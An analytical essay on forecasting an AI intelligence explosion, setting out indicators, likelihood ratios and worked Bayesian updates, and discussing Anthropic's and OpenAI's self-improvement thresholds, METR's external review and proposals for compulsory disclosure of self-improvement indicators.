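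Two people who put the probability at 1% and 40% could agree about everything that happened in 2026, including that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace and that OpenAI's agents still fail at most four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their estimates for full automation differ by a factor of about five, mainly because they disagree about whether agents that do well on work that machines can check will soon do well on work that machines can't check. Their estimates for what happens after automation differ by a factor of eight to nine, because they disagree about whether millions of AI researchers could keep making progress with a limited number of chips, and how far they would get before the improvements ran out.

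## Choosing observations that should change the probability

The estimate of about 10% should change when new evidence arrives. It is safer to decide by how much before seeing the evidence, because once a striking result is reported, almost anyone can explain why they expected it.

### Three accounts of the next two years

Most people who follow AI research closely expect something like one of these:

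- Explosion under way: AI's contribution to research keeps growing, and each generation of agents raises the pace by more than the last. At the leading companies, progress goes from at most twice the 2024-25 pace to at least three times by the end of 2027, then keeps climbing even where chips are scarce.
- Fast but steady: agents stay very useful, but ideas get harder to find about as quickly as agents improve. Progress mostly continues at 1.5 to 2.5 times the old pace. This account includes worlds where the speed-up grows a little more but never gets near tenfold.
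- Slowing: much of the speed-up of 2026 came from gains that companies can make only once, such as learning to use very large training runs. As those run out, the pace falls back to that of 2024-25 or lower.

The explosion account gets 10%, the final estimate from the previous section. The split of the remaining 90%, with 60% for steady progress and 30% for slowing, is a rough judgement.

An observation is useful if its probability differs a lot between the accounts. Better coding agents in 2027 are likely under the first two accounts and quite possible under the third, so seeing them would change our estimate little. The probabilities of the eight indicators below differ more. An indicator counts as "seen" if its entry in the explosion column is true by the end of 2027.

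| Indicator | Explosion under way | Fast but steady | Slowing | Latest value | Ratio if seen / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth with computing power held constant | clearly faster than in 2026 | about the same | slower | algorithms improve about 3× a year | 5 / 0.6 |
| Size of the speed-up | at least 3× | 1.5–2.5× | near 1× | 1.4–2× at Anthropic | 3 / 0.5 |
| Unassisted success on long research tasks | half of week-long tasks | half of two-day tasks | under half of day-long tasks | 35% at 4–8 hours | 2.5 / 0.6 |
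| Central ideas that come from models | at least half | a minority | almost none | a few, in one area at OpenAI | 4 / 0.7 |
| Time between model generations | six weeks or less | several months | longer than now | 11 weeks between two releases | 2 / 0.7 |
| Progress per unit of experiment computing power | rises faster with each model | rises slowly | falls | doubles in 3 or 14.6 months on one test | 3 / 0.6 |
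| Agreement between companies | at least three speed up together | jumps at different times | no new jumps | clear at Anthropic, unclear at OpenAI | 2 / 0.5 |
| Open-ended work | agents' papers usually pass expert review | some pass | few pass | neither of two passed | 2.5 / 0.6 |

The ratios are judgements that compare the explosion account with the other two combined. The 5 in the first row, for example, comes from assuming a 50% chance of seeing faster growth if an explosion is under way and a 10% chance if it isn't. The chances of not seeing it are 50% and 90%, which gives the 0.6.

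Multiplying all eight ratios would count the same evidence more than once, because five of the indicators measure the pace of progress and the other three measure how little agents need people. If every indicator appeared, the full product would raise a probability of 10% to over 99%. Using only the highest ratio from each group gives 5 × 4 = 20, which would raise it to 69%. Even that overstates the evidence, because the two groups overlap, since agents that supply good ideas will also speed up progress.

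### What makes some indicators better than others

Holding computing power constant rules out the most common alternative explanation for fast progress, which is that companies are using more of it. A company could train a model every six months on the same computing budget, using its best methods at the time. If the scores were 100, 106, 112 and 118, its methods would be improving at a steady rate. Scores of 100, 106, 115 and 129 would show gains that grow each time. The company would also have to report how many researchers it had hired, since a larger staff could produce the same pattern.

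The overall speed-up is easier to measure but has more possible causes. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by checking which of several curves, including straight lines and steepening curves, best predicted data it had held back. It attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, a change of method that people introduced. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and a future estimate of 3 with the same relative error would have an overlapping interval of about 2.4 to 4.4. Even an estimated threefold speed-up therefore might not prove that the speed-up had grown.

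For long tasks, the rate of improvement matters more than the level. If the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete on half their attempts keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 16 hours, or two working days, by the end of 2027. To reach 40 hours, or a working week, by then, it would have to double every three and a half months or faster.

OpenAI already has a way to track where ideas come from. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how the company used a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. The agents rarely chose directions in the first eight months of 2026. If choosing directions became a large part of their work, that would be more informative than another rise in total use.

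Progress per unit of experiment computing power bears directly on the most serious technical obstacle. The number of experiments cannot substitute for it because growth in computing power can also raise that number, as The Rundown AI points out about OpenAI's figures. TasteVal, a benchmark of experimental judgement, comes closer to measuring this progress, but its two measures give very different results. According to The Random Archivist, performance has recently doubled about every three months when measured by experimental computing power, but takes 14.6 months to double when measured by the quality reached on a fixed budget. Over a year, these rates give gains of about 16-fold and 1.8-fold. The fixed-budget measure is the better guide to what happens when chips are scarce.

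The time between generations is better measured by when researchers first use each model than by when it is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company scrapped one update and paused training of its most capable systems between those dates. The gap therefore reflects decisions about safety as well as the speed of research.

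The comparison between companies should become clearer in 2027. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Epoch AI's index now puts Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about level. If Anthropic's pace now falls from 26 points a year to about 16, much of its steeper trend was probably due to catching up.

Long tasks that have a score are easy to confuse with open-ended work. In an October test called RSI Arena, ten AI agents each received an experimental budget and a base model that had not been trained for chat, and all ten turned the model into a functioning assistant. The best agent closed a median of 76% of the gap to a professionally trained version. The result is impressive, but people had set the goal and the scoring scale, so it wouldn't count towards the last row of the table.

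All of these indicators could show no sign of an explosion for a while even if the loop had already passed its threshold. In Burtsev's model, a small extra improvement can grow by at most a fixed factor in each development cycle. If the factor is 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, the extra improvement needs over three and a half years to double. But a loop that weak couldn't produce an explosion by 2030. If the indicators still show no sign of one in 2027, that is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion by 2030 than against one ever happening.

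Burtsev also separates how much a better model could help research from how much of that help remains after checking, testing and use in the next model. If agents' ideas could raise research productivity by 20% but staff have time to check only half of them, productivity might rise by only 10%. A large improvement in agents' abilities can therefore leave the pace of research unchanged, and faster human review can increase it without a new model.

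### Working through one update

Suppose an outside evaluator looks inside a leading company in late 2027. The chance that the evaluator finds its models improving at least three times as fast as in 2024-25 might be 60% if an explosion is under way, 25% if progress is fast but steady, and 10% if progress is slowing, since evaluators can be wrong.

The chance of the finding without an explosion is the average of the last two, weighted by the 60% and 30%:

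(0.6 × 25% + 0.3 × 10%) / 0.9 = 20%

The finding is three times as likely if an explosion is under way as if one is not. Multiplying the odds by 3 therefore raises a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 25% (odds of 3 to 9). The same calculation can update the probabilities of all three accounts.

| Account | Before | Chance of the finding | After the finding | If the evaluator finds less than 3× |
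|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion under way | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Fast but steady | 60% | 25% | 62.5% | 59% |
| Slowing | 30% | 10% | 12.5% | 36% |

Steady progress is still the most probable explanation after a tripling. The finding mostly lowers the probability of a slowdown, and only part of the probability it loses shifts to an explosion.

A finding below three has to lower the estimate. The overall chance of a tripling is 24%, so someone who would go up to 25% after seeing one but stay at 10% otherwise expects to end up, on average, at 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 10%, or 13.6%. In that case, their estimate should already be 13.6% rather than 10%. If they would instead drop to about 5% after a finding below three, the average comes back to 10%.

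People often break this rule by treating each alarming report as evidence of an explosion and each dull one as a sign that it is merely delayed. It is also wrong to lower the estimate whenever a month passes without news if nobody has looked. A lack of news should lower the probability only to the extent that an explosion would have produced visible signs by then.

### Striking signs that hardly discriminate

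Under all three accounts, AI writes more code and agents spend more time running. News coverage can make such figures sound like results. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day, but OpenAI's figure was 3.1 workdays of running time, not output, for each human workday.

The combined revenue of AI companies can grow at an accelerating rate even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year, and another has revenue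 of 1 that grows tenfold every year. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold.

Viral networks of agents are even weaker evidence, since on Moltbook nothing the agents posted improved the models they ran on.

Celebrated mathematical results deserve somewhat more weight because they show real ability. By November there was a claimed computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, produced with Claude's help. But mathematics is unusually easy for a machine to check, so we should expect rapid progress on it under both the explosion and the steady account. The public also rarely learns how many attempts failed. A ratio of about 1.2 seems fair for another famous proof. An AI-designed training method that worked at full scale, with the failed attempts on record, would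 justify a much higher ratio.

Executives have reasons to announce self-improvement whether or not it is happening, since investors like to hear it. On Alphabet's earnings call in October, Sundar Pichai said AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases and that he expected RSI to speed them up further over the next year. An executive would probably say much the same if the steady account were true. A statement that could go against the company's interests is better evidence. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, which would constrain his own employer. But he may be responding to the data OpenAI published that weekend, which should not count twice. The same applies to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who moved his preferred year for full RSI from 2028 to 2027 after seeing results that included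 TasteVal.

### The thresholds companies have set for themselves

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at two years of progress, at the earlier rate, within one year. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra said that from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. According to press coverage of the share prospectus, Anthropic now says so too.

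Whether the threshold has been crossed may depend on what it counts. METR's 1.9 covers all causes, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for 1.7. Either way, the threshold is close to AI-driven acceleration as defined here, though for one company instead of the whole industry. It is still a fifth of the pace an intelligence explosion requires. The declaration adds almost nothing to METR's finding, because both use the same data.

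OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical requires either an AI research scientist better than any person, or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Later versions may word these levels differently.

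In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the models on 17 November, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement but its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not. OpenAI called Astra the first model it has deployed externally at this level, so an unreleased model could have reached it earlier. The company has not declared any model Critical for self-improvement. Headlines can mislead on this point because both models are rated Critical on a separate scale, cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

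OpenAI used five tests for the self-improvement rating. The model had to:

- find out why past OpenAI experiments had failed
- write faster low-level code for an OpenAI chip
- shorten the training of a small language model
- improve an already trained model on a fixed budget
- build models for machine learning competitions

On the third test, according to The Random Archivist, Astra's changes cut training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol's by 14.59%, making training about 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast, respectively. Mowshowitz calls the result a huge jump, but doesn't think the five tests alone give a great picture. In all five, someone else chose the model's goal, so they measure the work agents already do best.

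OpenAI is likely to declare High capability whether progress is explosive or steady, so that declaration deserves a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. A Critical declaration based on a sustained fivefold speed-up would be much stronger evidence. If OpenAI had a 40% chance of making one by the end of 2028 with an explosion under way, and a 4% chance without one, the declaration would raise a 10% estimate of an explosion to 53%.

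### METR's review of Anthropic's earlier risk case

A company's statement that it has not crossed a threshold also needs outside checking. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument and concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support it.

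METR also found a counting error in Anthropic's summary of the staff survey. One person had left a question unanswered, and the summary counted the missing answer as a no. One answer can matter in a survey this small.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. The lack of such reports counts as evidence because Opus 4.6 had been available for months, and someone would probably have noticed if it could automate a whole field of research.

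METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and measures that would give earlier warning. For indicators like those in the table, a company's "no" deserves little weight until someone outside the company has seen the questions and the answers.

### Writing a forecast that others can score

"AI will speed up dramatically soon" can never be wrong. A usable forecast has a date, a number, a way of deciding the outcome and a list of conditions that would cancel it. Using the update above, one could read:

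> By 31 December 2027, an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models will publish a central estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind improved its best models at least three times as fast over twelve months as between March 2024 and October 2025. The forecast probability is 24%. The forecast is void if no evaluator with that access publishes an estimate of the rate of improvement, or if companies or governments deliberately hold back frontier development for three months or more.

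Three times the old pace is about 41 points in a year on Anthropic's scale. If the benchmarks saturate before then, an evaluator has to judge the pace instead, and the forecaster should name that evaluator in the forecast. The forecaster should also write down the planned updates, to 25% after a yes and about 5% after a no, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 24% scores 0.58 if the event happens and 0.06 if it doesn't. Someone who starts with a 1% chance of an explosion, and divides the rest between the other accounts in the same proportions, should forecast 20% here, while someone who starts at 40% should forecast 36%. These forecasts are close enough that it would take many of them to show who understands the subject better, so it is worth writing one for every row of the table and for several dates.

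A weakness of the cancelling conditions is that a company could void the forecast by refusing evaluators access. A refusal would itself be weak evidence, though stronger if the company had let evaluators in the year before.

### Who can see the indicators

The companies can see almost all of this, but the public can see very little. Outsiders can test released models, count the days between releases and repeat experiments on open-ended work, but they can't measure growth at constant computing power, trace where ideas came from or test unreleased models.

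Evaluators' access is in between. METR saw enough at Anthropic, including how the company internally credited contributions, to judge most rows of the table for that company. Readers of the public version can't do the same, because Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Some of the material from the February dispute was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a supplement from Anthropic that included results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

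There are several proposals to make disclosure compulsory. In September, OpenAI argued that the public can't have a say in how AI develops without understanding how AI drives research inside the companies. It also proposed in a policy blueprint that AI companies be required to track and publicly report indicators of RSI, and repeated the proposal in its September and November reports. OpenAI would give up little under this rule, because it already publishes such figures and its rivals would have to do the same. The rule is still a good idea, and it could easily include Ord's suggestion that companies report their generation times. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should want to see the full METR report.

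A reporting rule would need fixed definitions. OpenAI changed its method between its two reports, so even one company's results can't be compared cleanly. A modest rule could require companies to report four things twice a year: scores for their best model, released or not, with the date its training ended; total computing power for research and for training; success on a fixed set of old research tasks; and the time between successive internal models.

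None of these would reveal how to build anything, but they would show rivals who was ahead, and a company that learned it was behind might hurry. Companies could also tune their models to the chosen tasks. Confidential reports to a regulator or an auditor would reduce both problems, though the public would then depend on the auditor much as readers now depend on METR. The recipient should collect reports from several companies, because Burtsev's result implies that the industry can pass the threshold even when no single company's figures show it.
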